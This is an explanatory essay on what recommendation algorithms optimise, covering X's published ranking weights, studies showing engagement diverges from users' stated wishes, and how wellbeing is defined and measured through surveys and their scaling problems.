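# Defining and measuring user wellbeing, intelligence and being well liked as objectives for recommendation algorithms

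## What does a recommendation algorithm aim at now, and why look for another target?

A recommendation algorithm, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items such as posts, videos or articles for a particular user. The ordered list is called a feed. Most large feeds start with the items the user is most likely to engage with. Engagement means behaviour that a platform can log, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent watching. Some researchers have proposed that a feed should aim to benefit the user instead, for example by increasing their happiness or knowledge.

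### How a feed is built

X, formerly Twitter, offers the clearest view of what a recommendation algorithm aims at. In August 2026 the company published the code that ranks and filters its default feed, For You, along with the numerical settings. It held back some parts, including the systems that use X's AI model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, as Kumari notes in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. JOPR's blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* follows one request through the code. Its author read the code with AI help, so the finer details should be treated with some caution, but Social Media Today reports the same main weights, based on a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code.

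When a user opens the app, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. The rest come from a model that represents the user's history and each post as lists of numbers and retrieves posts whose numbers match the user's. A ranking model then predicts about sixty responses the user might have to each candidate, including the chance of a like, reply, copied link, mute or report, and how many seconds the user will look at it. The system combines these predictions into a ranking score for each post. Finally, it re-ranks the posts, adjusting some scores and dropping some posts. The system keeps 50 posts after scoring and shows 35; the extra 15 are there to replace posts that later checks remove.

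The ranking score is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_n p_n$$

Each $p$ is the predicted chance of one response (or a predicted amount, for viewing time), and each $w$ is a weight the company sets. In August the weights included 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link and −43.2 for tapping "not interested". The example below scores three invented posts, with invented predictions, on those four responses, first with X's reply weight of 5 and then with a reply weight of 1.

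| Post | Like | Reply | Copy link | "Not interested" | Score, reply weight 5 | Score, reply weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 30% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.227 | 0.147 |
| A politician's attack on opponents | 4% | 8% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.307 | −0.013 |
| An explainer on heat pumps | 10% | 1% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.254 | 0.214 |

The photo's first score, with the reply weight at 5, is 0.5 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.02 + 20 × 0.001 − 43.2 × 0.001 = 0.227. At that weight, the attack ranks first, the explainer second and the photo last, although this user is more than seven times as likely to like the photo as the attack. With the reply weight at 1, the explainer ranks first and the attack last. The posts, the user and the predictions are the same in both cases, and the only difference is the reply weight, which the company changed in a settings file.

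The weights multiply the predicted chances of actions, but people often misread them as points for actions that have already happened. A report's weight is −234, which is 468 times the size of a like's, and some people wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that their predicted chance is tiny, and without a huge weight the prediction would have no effect on the ranking.

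Re-ranking can matter as much as the sum. According to JOPR, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, with a minimum of 25% for later posts. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. If the user in the example does not follow the politician, the attack's score falls from 0.307 to 0.230, which puts it behind the explainer even with the reply weight at 5. Another step penalises posts that are too similar to each other.

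### What X and Meta have published since

The August numbers are already out of date. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release of the code with an AI model, gives the weights for early December 2026 as 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". The penalty has risen in steps since August, but the weight of a like has risen faster, so "not interested" now counts for about 79 times as much as a like, down from 86 times in August. X has also begun to label posts that fish for replies. X says these posts get no credit for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm that the last switch for this is on.

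Viewing time has become more important over a longer period. When Twitter published its ranking formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* found no sign that the formula counted pausing over a tweet, and welcomed this because people slow down for trashy content they would never share. The August 2026 code adds 0.004 to a post's score for each predicted second of viewing, so about two minutes count as much as a like predicted with certainty. In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, announced a better model for predicting viewing time and another for finding posts that people read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* presents this as a move away from likes, reposts and replies. The size of the move is unclear because X has not disclosed how much the new models count relative to the older signals, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk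 Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* points out.

Meta gives far less detail. *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026), its October announcement about Facebook, describes a system that infers interests from what people like, comment on and watch, "among thousands of other signals", but gives no weights. It says users can now type what they want to see more or less of, and a language model adjusts the recommendations within the same session. This is a real addition because a typed request, unlike a second of viewing, states what someone wants. But Meta does not disclose how much a request counts against the other signals.

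### What a measure is for

A recommender's target is the outcome we want it to bring about, such as a happier user. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the target. Every term in X's formula is a proxy for something, even if the company has never written down what that is.

Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error; if two-thirds of the differences between people's answers to a question are real and a third is noise, the reliability is 0.67. Platforms' data is highly reliable but much less valid. A log of seconds watched contains almost no recording error, whereas a single question about how someone feels today contains plenty. Collecting more data reduces noise, because random errors cancel out across many answers, but it does not improve validity. If watch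 time does not track happiness, a billion hours of viewing data will give a very precise estimate of something other than happiness.

How good a measure has to be also depends on its job, and there are three jobs that people tend to run together.

- **Auditing a system.** An auditor wants to know whether a feed, on the whole, leaves its users better or worse off. A questionnaire answered by several hundred people may be enough, and it can take months.
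- **Setting a team's goal.** Engineers compare two versions of a feed by giving each to a random group of users. They need a figure that can differ between the groups within weeks. The "user active seconds" that Musk celebrated alongside the October changes are a figure of this sort.
- **Training or ranking.** The system needs a number for every pairing of a user with a post, at the moment the app opens. No one can survey a user about a post that the user has not seen, so a slow outcome enters the score only through a model that predicts it, for instance one trained on past survey answers.

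Each job puts more pressure on the measure than the one before. An audit question that nobody optimises can stay accurate for years. But engineers, software and everyone who posts all optimise a term in the ranking score, and a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise it, which is known as Goodhart's law. X's labels for reply-fishing posts look like an attempt to repair this kind of damage. A happiness questionnaire could therefore work very well in an audit and still be useless as a ranking weight.

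### Why engagement is a poor guide

Engagement would be a fair proxy for what people want if their choices always matched their preferences, an assumption economists call revealed preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the problem with a party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could refill it, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away, even though they would eat a second bowl too. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right. The host therefore can't tell whether the guest wants more just from seeing that the bowl is empty.

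Their model splits the user into two decision-makers: an impulsive system 1 and a reflective system 2, whose judgment is taken as what the user really wants. Each item in the user's stream is worth $\bar{v}$ to system 2 on average, and the time it takes would have been worth $W$ elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability $q$ that system 2 still gets something out of the session; otherwise, further items are worth nothing to it. With probability $p$, an item engages system 1, and the user automatically moves on to the next one. System 2 can leave only when system 1 is not engaged. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, knowing that system 1 may keep the user there longer than system 2 wants.

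From these assumptions one can work out what a session looks like. Useful items number $1/(1-q)$ on average. After them come $p/(1-p)$ items, on average, that the user views only because system 1 keeps going, and each of these costs $W$. The net benefit of a session is therefore

$$\frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The table sets $W$ at 1 and $\bar{v}$ at 2.

| Chance that system 2 still benefits ($q$) | Pull on system 1 ($p$) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
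|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 (would be 21.5) | 0 (would be −1.5) |
| 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

If a platform starts at the second row and tests a version with more impulsive pull, sessions lengthen from 14 items to 19 and the test looks like a success, but the benefit to the user falls from 6 to 1. If the platform then increases the pull slightly more, the user stops opening the app, which is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain heavy users who quit "cold turkey". Sessions in the last row are about as long as in the third, but the user gets twenty times the benefit, so the platform can't distinguish these two users by session length.

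In the model, the platform wants its users to be well off but goes wrong because it treats their behaviour as their preference, so a change of motive alone would not fix the problem. The model does not imply that everything that appeals to impulse is bad, since users also value some of it on reflection. But it cannot tell us how much of any actual feed is content of that kind. It also assumes that the reflective self is the one to listen to, which not everyone will accept. Two research groups have asked people on X about their feeds to find out how far these diverge from what they want on reflection.

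### Two audits of X

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based feed would have shown each user, and the researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, reporting what emotions the author expressed, what they themselves felt, whether the tweet was political, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Comparing the two sets removes the effect of whom people had chosen to follow, which had confounded earlier work.

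The differences are in standard deviations (SD), which express a gap relative to how much the ratings vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Tweets in the engagement-based feed expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24). Readers felt angrier (0.27), and a little sadder (0.09), more anxious (0.12) and happier (0.12). The rise in negative feelings surprised the researchers, who had predicted that the feed would leave people happier and less angry. They reasoned that a platform that tests for whether users come back should end up with pleasant content.

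Twitter's own experiments had shown that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the platform, but users' stated preferences were mixed. Overall, they preferred the tweets in that feed by only 0.06 SD, and for political tweets they preferred those in the chronological feed by 0.18 SD. Engagement therefore carries some information about what users want, but it misleads most on subjects people argue about.

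Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's stated wishes. The new feed was less angry and happier. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side; the share of political tweets attacking that side stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility largely fixed the problem. These results are limited by the small pool of tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, and by a sample that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. Rating tweets one by one also differs from scrolling, and the study did not measure lasting effects.

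The second audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compares the feed with people's values. The team recruited 715 American adults who used X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a standard inventory of 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and installed an extension that collected both their For You feed and the feed of accounts they followed. The team then scored the posts on the same 19 values. Posts from followed accounts matched participants' stated values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote a post into For You if it clashed with the user's values than if it fitted them (summarised in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026).

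Replies explain this. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they often reply to object. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), yet they seem to have had an outsized influence on what people saw next. An angry reply raises the predicted chance that the user will reply again, and if the algorithm weights replies heavily, it then shows more posts of the same kind, as with the politician's attack in the table of invented posts. The amplified content was more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers, writing in the South African outlet Stuff, attributed this to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to. Epstein was more guarded with 404 Media, saying there might simply be more right-wing content on X.

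This study was observational and did not test the effect of changing the reply weight, so the causal role of replies is a plausible inference. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supported it when he responded in August 2026 that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds. He said X had since fixed this by favouring replies to friends. The published code does contain such a rule, which raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by people who follow each other. In the invented example, that would raise the friend's photo from 0.227 to 0.527 and put it first. Bier said the change had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but gave no data. If so, the feed that Epstein and colleagues measured in 2024 no longer exists, but their study still shows that one badly chosen proxy can make a feed conflict with its user's stated values.

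Neither audit shows that ranking by stated wishes or values would make anyone's life better. People can ask for posts that do them no good, and Epstein himself worries about feeds that show people only posts matching their own values. What people say they want is a closer proxy for what benefits them than what they click on, but it is still a proxy.

### Where the search for other targets began

People in and around the technology industry complained about engagement for years before anyone treated choosing a replacement as a research problem. Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that recommenders should serve what users would want if they had more information and more time to think. They wrote the 2019 essay for the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. They imagined a recommender that users could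 tell about long-term goals, such as getting fit or seeing more of their friends, and a monthly summary in which users could correct how their time had been divided. Facebook's new text box is a more modest version of the first idea, since it takes requests for topics rather than life goals.

Their case for urgency was weaker. They estimated that poorly aligned recommenders deprived the world of a million years of healthy life annually, assuming that better ones would improve each hour of use by 1%, but one of the two admitted to very low confidence that the numbers were meaningful. In 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was weak. They were also interested in recommenders as a place to practise aligning more powerful AI systems with human values.

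Vendrov and Nixon then co-wrote a more practical paper, *What Are You Optimizing For?* (2020), with Jonathan Stray (the first author), Steven Adler and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. It collected cases in which companies had already changed their recommenders to promote values such as diversity, wellbeing or accuracy. The companies had usually handled one problem at a time and had seldom involved users. The paper called for, among other things, useful measures of whether a recommender serves people's values.

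Four possible targets test that demand, because many people want them for themselves and no platform logs them. The user could become happier, better liked by other people, more intelligent, or more knowledgeable. Intelligence and knowledge are separate aims, since someone can learn many facts about heat pumps without getting better at solving unfamiliar problems. Being well liked means that other people like the user, which is different from the "like" that platforms record. The like that X weights at 0.708 is a tap under a post, and it shows at most that the user liked the content. Someone can give many likes, and receive thousands from strangers, and still be disliked by the people around them.

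## What is wellbeing, and how is it measured?

A platform that wants to make its users happier first has to decide what counts as success. In the early 2010s Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at YouTube, urged the company to maximise watch time. He reasoned that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video (Stray, 2020, *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*). YouTube later learned that people who watched for longer were not always having a good time, and began surveying viewers about whether particular recommendations had satisfied them. It could not have found this problem using Goodrow's definition, which treated watch time and happiness as the same thing.

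### Three accounts of wellbeing

In philosophy, a person's wellbeing is whatever makes their life go well for them. Hedonists think only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well. Desire theorists think people do well when they get what they want. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

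Suppose Ana, a nurse, opens an app after a late shift with twenty minutes to spare. The recommender can show her comedy clips, which she would enjoy most. It can show her a Portuguese lesson, which she would enjoy less, but she is moving to Lisbon and has told the app that she wants to learn. Or it can show her a long post by an old friend whose mother has just died. Ana would find the post painful and does not want to see it tonight.

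A hedonist would have the feed show Ana the clips, unless the lesson would bring her more enjoyment later, once she can talk to her neighbours in Lisbon. A desire theorist would probably choose the lesson. But Ana wants the clips too, so the theorist has to say which desires count. Many desire theorists count the desires she would have if she were well informed and thinking calmly, which are close to those of the reflective "system 2" in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. An objective-list theorist could choose the friend's post, because being a good friend is part of a good life even when she neither enjoys nor wants it.

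Surveys reflect these theories only loosely. *Converting measures of mental health and wellbeing into WELLBYs* (Dupret, McGuire and colleagues, 2024) matches questions about feelings to hedonism, questions about satisfaction with life to desire theories, and questions about meaning to the objective list. But someone can be satisfied with life because they wrongly believe they have what they want, such as a faithful partner. And a person who rates their activities as worthwhile is reporting a feeling of worth, which an objective-list theorist would not accept as proof that the activities are worthwhile.

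Surveys can measure subjective wellbeing, which is how people rate their own lives and feelings. *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), part of the OECD's guidelines for statistical offices, divides it into three components. Life evaluation is a person's considered judgment of their life, affect is what they feel at a particular time, and eudaimonia is their sense of living well, with meaning, competence and autonomy.

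### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick tested hedonism with a thought experiment about a machine that can give you any experience you like. You could choose a lifetime of experiences in advance, then float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, convinced that you were really writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse. If only experiences mattered, refusing would be a mistake, so he concluded that other things matter too: actually doing things, being a certain kind of person, and being in contact with reality.

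A feed could create a modest version of the machine. If bots posted admiring comments under everything Ana wrote, and she thought they were people, she might well be happier, and a survey of her mood would correctly record the improvement. But nobody would like her any more than before, and she would presumably be upset to find out that her admirers were bots. Anyone who thinks Ana has lost something even if she never finds out does not accept happiness as the only aim.

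Hedonists reply that people may refuse the machine because they are attached to the life they have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine that their life so far had been a simulation, and whether they would leave it for their real one. When he said nothing about the real life, 46% chose to stay. When he said they were really rich artists in Monaco, 50% stayed, and when he said they were really in a maximum-security prison, 87% did. If contact with reality mattered to people above all else, most would have left in every version. Hedonists can also argue that wanting something does not make it good for you, and that people may have learned to value the truth because false beliefs usually lead to disappointment.

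This reply weakens Nozick's argument but doesn't show that happiness is the only aim. About half of the students who knew nothing about their real life still chose it, without being promised that they would enjoy it more. People seem to care about both their experiences and reality, and to be biased towards whatever they already have.

### The main instruments

The table gives a sample item from each of the most common measures. The last row is for experience sampling, in which a phone prompts people at random moments during the day.

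| Instrument | Sample item | Period covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-satisfaction question | "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" | "These days" | One answer, 0 to 10 |
| Cantril ladder | Which step are you on, if the top is the best possible life for you? (paraphrased) | Now | One answer, 0 to 10 |
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | "In most ways my life is close to my ideal." | Life as a whole | Sum of five answers from 1 to 7: 5 to 35 |
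| WHO-5 | "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" | Past two weeks | Sum of five answers from 0 to 5, times 4: 0 to 100 |
| PANAS (Positive and Negative Affect Schedule) | How much do you feel "interested", or "upset"? | From this moment to "in general" | Two sums of ten answers from 1 to 5: 10 to 50 each |
| OECD affect questions | How much of yesterday did you feel happy, or worried? (paraphrased) | Yesterday | Average positive minus average negative answer: −10 to +10 |
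| PERMA Profiler | "How often do you become absorbed in what you are doing?" | Life in general | Average of three answers from 0 to 10 for each of five areas |
| Experience sampling | "How are you feeling right now?" | The moment | Average over all prompts |

The life-satisfaction question is standard in official statistics. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) puts it first in a set of three questions that takes about a minute. The other two cover how worthwhile people find what they do and how much pain they felt in the past week. The OECD wants statisticians to report the share of people who answer 4 or less as well as the average, since an average can hide a group who are doing badly. Stray favours the question for platforms too, because answers track major life decisions and are similarly reliable across cultures.

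The Cantril ladder looks almost the same as a life satisfaction question, but August Nilsson and colleagues found in 2024 that the picture of a ladder makes people think more about wealth and power. A feed full of posts about other people's holidays could therefore lower a user's score on the ladder without changing their satisfaction much.

People who take the WHO-5, the World Health Organization's wellbeing index, report how often they have felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and how often their days were full of things that interest them. Someone who answers 4, 3, 3, 2 and 3 has a sum of 15, which is multiplied by 4 to give a score of 60. The OECD counts scores below 50 as low. Clinical researchers often use the index as an outcome in trials, and many treat a change of 10 points as meaningful.

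The PANAS measures good and bad feelings separately because people can have plenty of both on the same day. Its twenty words include "excited", "alert" and "inspired", but not "happy", "sad" or "calm". An exciting feed could therefore raise the positive score, while a feed that helped people relax might not. The OECD's questions about how people felt yesterday do cover calm. But one person's yesterday may be unusual, so the OECD advises against using these questions with fewer than 2,000 respondents, a number a large platform could easily reach. Partly for this reason, the OECD removed them from the core set in the 2025 revision of its guidelines (OECD, 2025, annex).

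The PERMA Profiler is named after psychologist Martin Seligman's five elements of wellbeing: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Engagement here means being absorbed in an activity, not the clicks and comments that platforms log. The two can still overlap, because one item measures how often people lose track of time while doing something they enjoy. A user who scrolls until two in the morning could truthfully give a high answer even if they regretted the evening.

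Experience sampling, which prompts people during the day to rate how they feel, depends least on memory. In 2010 Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert used it to have 2,250 adults rate their feelings from 0 to 100. A cheaper alternative is a diary in which people list what they did and rate each activity from −3 (very unpleasant) to +3 (very pleasant). The OECD calls feelings data from time-use diaries the gold standard for population surveys. Researchers can also calculate the U-index, the share of a person's time that is mainly unpleasant. If Ana spends two of her sixteen waking hours in activities she finds unpleasant, her U-index is 12.5%. Both methods take effort, and people may skip experience-sampling prompts when they are busiest or most miserable.

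### How stable are the answers?

To check stability, researchers ask the same people the same questions twice and correlate the answers. A correlation of 1 means that everyone keeps their place relative to everyone else, and 0 means that the first answers don't help predict the second. Alan Krueger and David Schkade questioned 229 women two weeks apart and in 2008 reported a correlation of 0.59 for life satisfaction. The correlation for the five-item Satisfaction with Life Scale is higher, about 0.82 over two months, because some of the errors in single answers cancel out. Over four years it falls to about 0.54, and much of that drop is probably due to real changes in people's lives.

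The stability of scores also depends on the period the questions ask about. When people took the PANAS twice, eight weeks apart, their scores for feelings "in general" correlated at 0.68 for positive feelings and 0.71 for negative ones, compared with 0.47 and 0.39 for feelings "today". The general version isn't better just because it is more stable. Someone whose feelings have changed over two months should give a different answer, and a researcher who wants to detect the effect of a new feed needs a measure that can change. WHO-5 scores should also be able to change, since the questions ask about the past two weeks and a retest more than two weeks later covers an entirely different period. The PERMA Profiler asks about life in general, so its scores should be steadier, though its engagement items are less consistent with one another than those for the other areas.

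A single phone prompt tells us little about someone's usual mood, but an average of many can tell us a lot. If one rating has reliability $r$, and errors are independent, the average of $k$ ratings has reliability

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If $r$ is 0.3, one day with six prompts gives a reliability of 0.72, and a week gives 0.95. In practice the gain is smaller because errors are not independent. For example, someone with flu will give low ratings all week.

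Different measures can also give conflicting results about who is doing well. Andreas Knabe and colleagues found in 2010 that unemployed Germans were much less satisfied with their lives than employed ones, but felt about as good over the course of a day. They enjoyed similar activities less, but did not have to spend the day at work, which most people enjoy less than leisure. A feed could likewise make a user's evenings more pleasant while they grow less satisfied with where their life is going. But Dupret and colleagues found that in studies of psychotherapy, other psychological programmes and cash transfers, the effects on symptom scales for depression and anxiety differed from the effects on wellbeing questions by only 0.02 standard deviations on average. Feeds are different from these interventions, so the two types of measure may not match as closely for them.

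### Mood, adaptation and personal scales

A famous finding that the weather affects how satisfied people say they are with their lives has not held up well. In 1983, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore phoned people on sunny and rainy days. Those interviewed on rainy days were less satisfied with their whole lives, unless the interviewer had first mentioned the weather. This suggested that people consult their mood when asked about their lives, and discount it only when they notice its cause. But in 2013, Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless examined answers from more than a million Americans and found no reliable effect of the weather on life satisfaction.

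Earlier questions in a survey can change how people rate their wellbeing. In Gallup's daily survey of Americans, Angus Deaton found that people placed themselves more than half a step lower on the Cantril ladder if interviewers had just asked them about politics. The OECD therefore recommends putting wellbeing questions near the start of a survey, after neutral ones about age or household. It also warns that people give higher answers by phone than face to face, and often lower ones online. If a platform asks about life satisfaction in the middle of a feed, the answers will probably reflect the last few posts. A large sample would average out random differences in mood, but not the feed's effect on mood. To learn about people's lives rather than their mood while scrolling, a platform would have to ask them at other times.

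Adaptation, the tendency to get used to changes in one's life, is harder to deal with. In a study published in 1978, Philip Brickman and colleagues interviewed 22 lottery winners, 22 people from the same area and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The accident victims were clearly less happy, although popular accounts often present the study as proof that people get used to everything. Later surveys that followed people for years found that, on average, people who marry return to roughly their earlier level of satisfaction within a few years, while people who become severely disabled or lose their jobs recover only partly.

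If a rise in happiness disappears after three months, the feeling may have faded, or people may still feel better but have raised their standards, so that what they once called an 8 is now a 7. One partial check is an OECD question that asks people how satisfied they were a year ago, so that they rate both years by today's standards. But their answers then depend on memory. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses adaptation to argue that AI assistants should have a mode that developers judge by long-term outcomes rather than immediate approval. The same argument applies to feeds, because a two-week test can't distinguish a lasting benefit from a novelty.

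People also use the numbers differently. In 2023 Daniel Benjamin and colleagues asked about 3,350 Americans to rate the same things, such as the life of a person described to them, so that differences in their ratings reflected how they used the scale. These differences were substantial and varied with age, education and other characteristics, which means comparisons between such groups can be misleading.

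Suppose that Ana rates two such descriptions 2 and 8, while Ben rates them 4 and 6. One point on Ben's scale then equals three points on Ana's. If Ben rates his own life 5.5, this corresponds to 2 + (5.5 − 4) × 3 = 6.5 on Ana's scale. If Ana rates her own life 6, she would look happier than Ben without this correction, even though he is doing better.

This matters less in an experiment that assigns people to feeds at random, because both groups will contain similar numbers of people like Ana and people like Ben. It matters more if a platform trains a model on the answers. The model may learn to identify people who tend to choose high scores, and the platform will mistake this for knowledge about what makes them happy.

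### Can the answers rank two groups at all?

Economists have long doubted such numbers. In the 1930s they largely gave up measuring feelings and came to define utility by people's preferences instead (Happier Lives Institute, *The comparability of subjective scales*). Revealed preference, the basis for treating a click as evidence of a benefit, comes from this tradition. Economists took up wellbeing surveys again in the 1970s, but Bond and Lang (2019) argued in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that the results cannot support the comparisons researchers make with them.

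They start from the premise that answers such as "pretty happy" and "very happy" are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no known distance between them. To calculate an average, researchers have to assume the distances. Here are invented answers from users of two feeds.

| Answer | Feed A | Feed B | Value with equal steps | Value with a larger lower step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not too happy | 20% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
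| Pretty happy | 50% | 75% | 1 | 2 |
| Very happy | 30% | 15% | 2 | 3 |
| Average, feed A | | | 1.10 | 1.90 |
| Average, feed B | | | 1.05 | 1.95 |

Feed A scores higher if the steps between answers are equal, but the ranking reverses once the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 1.5 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy", even though users' answers are the same. Feed A has more users at both extremes, so the result depends on how much lifting people out of unhappiness matters compared with making contented people very happy.

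Choosing the right steps would not settle which feed's users are happier, because people who give the same answer can still differ in how happy they are. The "very happy" users of one feed might be ecstatic, while those of the other are barely happy enough to choose that answer. To deal with this, researchers often assume that happiness follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and estimate its mean and spread from the answers. Bond and Lang showed that this method determines which group is happier on average only if both groups have exactly the same spread.

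To see why, suppose that the estimates for feed A are a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, and those for feed B are 0 and 1.1. Feed A is ahead. But we could equally well suppose that true happiness is $e^x$, where $x$ is the number on the estimated scale. Everyone keeps their place in the order, so this fits the survey answers just as well. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $e^x$ is

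$$e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$$

The exponent is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.600 for feed A and 0 + 0.605 = 0.605 for feed B. Feed B is now ahead because its users' happiness varies more and the new scale gives extra weight to the very happiest people. If the group that led on the original scale had been the more varied one, a scale that gave extra weight to the unhappiest people would have reversed the order. Bond and Lang examined nine well-known areas of happiness research and rejected, in all of them, the conditions under which the answers alone could rank the groups.

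### Replies to Bond and Lang

The mathematics is right, so critics have asked how unusual a scale would have to be to reverse a real finding. On the exponential scale above, each extra standard deviation adds 2.7 times as much happiness as the one before, and few people would describe their feelings like that. Michael Plant argues in *A Happy Probability* (2024) that the choice between "ordinal" and "cardinal" (equally spaced) is too narrow, and that researchers should find out how close to equal the spacing is.

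Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*, reviewed evidence that people treat the numbers on the scale as roughly evenly spaced. In German survey data they found that, for many demographic variables, reversing the sign of the result was either impossible or required implausible spacing. They also showed that changing the distances between answers can reverse which group is ahead unless the same group has the smaller share of people at or below every answer except the highest. In the invented example, feed A can lose its lead because it has more users at or below "not too happy" (20% against 10%) but fewer at or below "pretty happy" (70% against 85%).

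Kaiser and Lepinteur (*Measuring the Unmeasurable*, 2025, latest version June 2026) directly measured how far apart people consider the numbers on a life satisfaction scale to be. They asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then to place the numbers along a line at the distances they had in mind when answering. The numbers started at random positions to avoid suggesting an answer. About 36% of those who passed the checks said they had wanted perfectly equal gaps, and most of the others had gaps that were close to equal.

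To summarise unevenness, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the gaps by its largest possible value. A score of 0 means equal gaps, and 1 means a single gap takes up the whole scale. The average was 0.17, and three other methods mostly gave lower figures. In the invented example, the order of the feeds reverses when the lower gap takes up 60% of the scale and the upper one 40%, which is a score of 0.20, only slightly above the average. Feed A's lead would therefore be fragile, though the comparison is rough because the survey had eleven possible answers rather than three.

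They then reran the regressions in 73 economics papers on wellbeing, with more than 28,000 estimates. If any spacing is allowed, about 60% of the estimates can change sign. If the spacing is about as uneven as it is for people on average, 25% can. Main findings that were statistically significant at the 5% level almost never reversed under these plausible spacings. The researchers also addressed the concern about differences within an answer by comparing whole-number life ratings with ratings on a continuous scale. The results were nearly identical.

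For a platform, these results are much more reassuring about the direction of an effect than about its size. If a large experiment finds that one feed makes people more satisfied than another, uneven spacing is unlikely to have produced the result. But estimates that only just reached significance could often lose it. Kaiser and Lepinteur also found that the size of one effect relative to another, such as unemployment compared with income, could change a great deal even with plausible spacing. The weights in a ranking score depend on such comparisons.

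Another reply is that people's answers predict what they do later. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used about 700,000 observations from Britain, Germany and Australia to test whether satisfaction with a home, partner, job or health predicted a move, separation, job change or hospital visit the next year. It did in all three countries, and the relationship was close to a straight line. In nine of the twelve comparisons, one satisfaction score predicted the outcome better than a set of facts such as income, education and marital status, although the margins were often tiny.

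This is good evidence that the answers are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that the points on the scale are equally far apart. A straight line between satisfaction scores and resignations shows that the scale is even only if the chance of resigning also rises evenly with unhappiness, and nobody knows whether it does. An uneven scale and an uneven chance of resigning could together produce a straight line. The scores also concerned particular parts of life, while a platform would probably ask about life as a whole.

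Another possible solution is to use response times, which an app can record at no extra cost. People answer faster when their feelings are far from the border between two answers, so response times give information about differences among people who chose the same answer. In 2023, Nick Netzer and Shuo Liu proposed using them to rank groups without assuming a bell curve. In its annex, the OECD mentions this work among the rebuttals to Bond and Lang and concludes that wellbeing data are meaningful for policy.

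### Inferring mood from text and sensors

Surveys reach only some users some of the time, so platforms have tried to infer how people feel from data they already hold. In 2010 Facebook researcher Adam Kramer published an index of "gross national happiness" that counted positive and negative words in status updates. The index rose on holidays, as expected, and users who wrote more positive words were slightly more satisfied with their lives. But Ning Wang and colleagues compared the index with users' scores on the Satisfaction with Life Scale over a year and found that it was not a valid measure of users' wellbeing.

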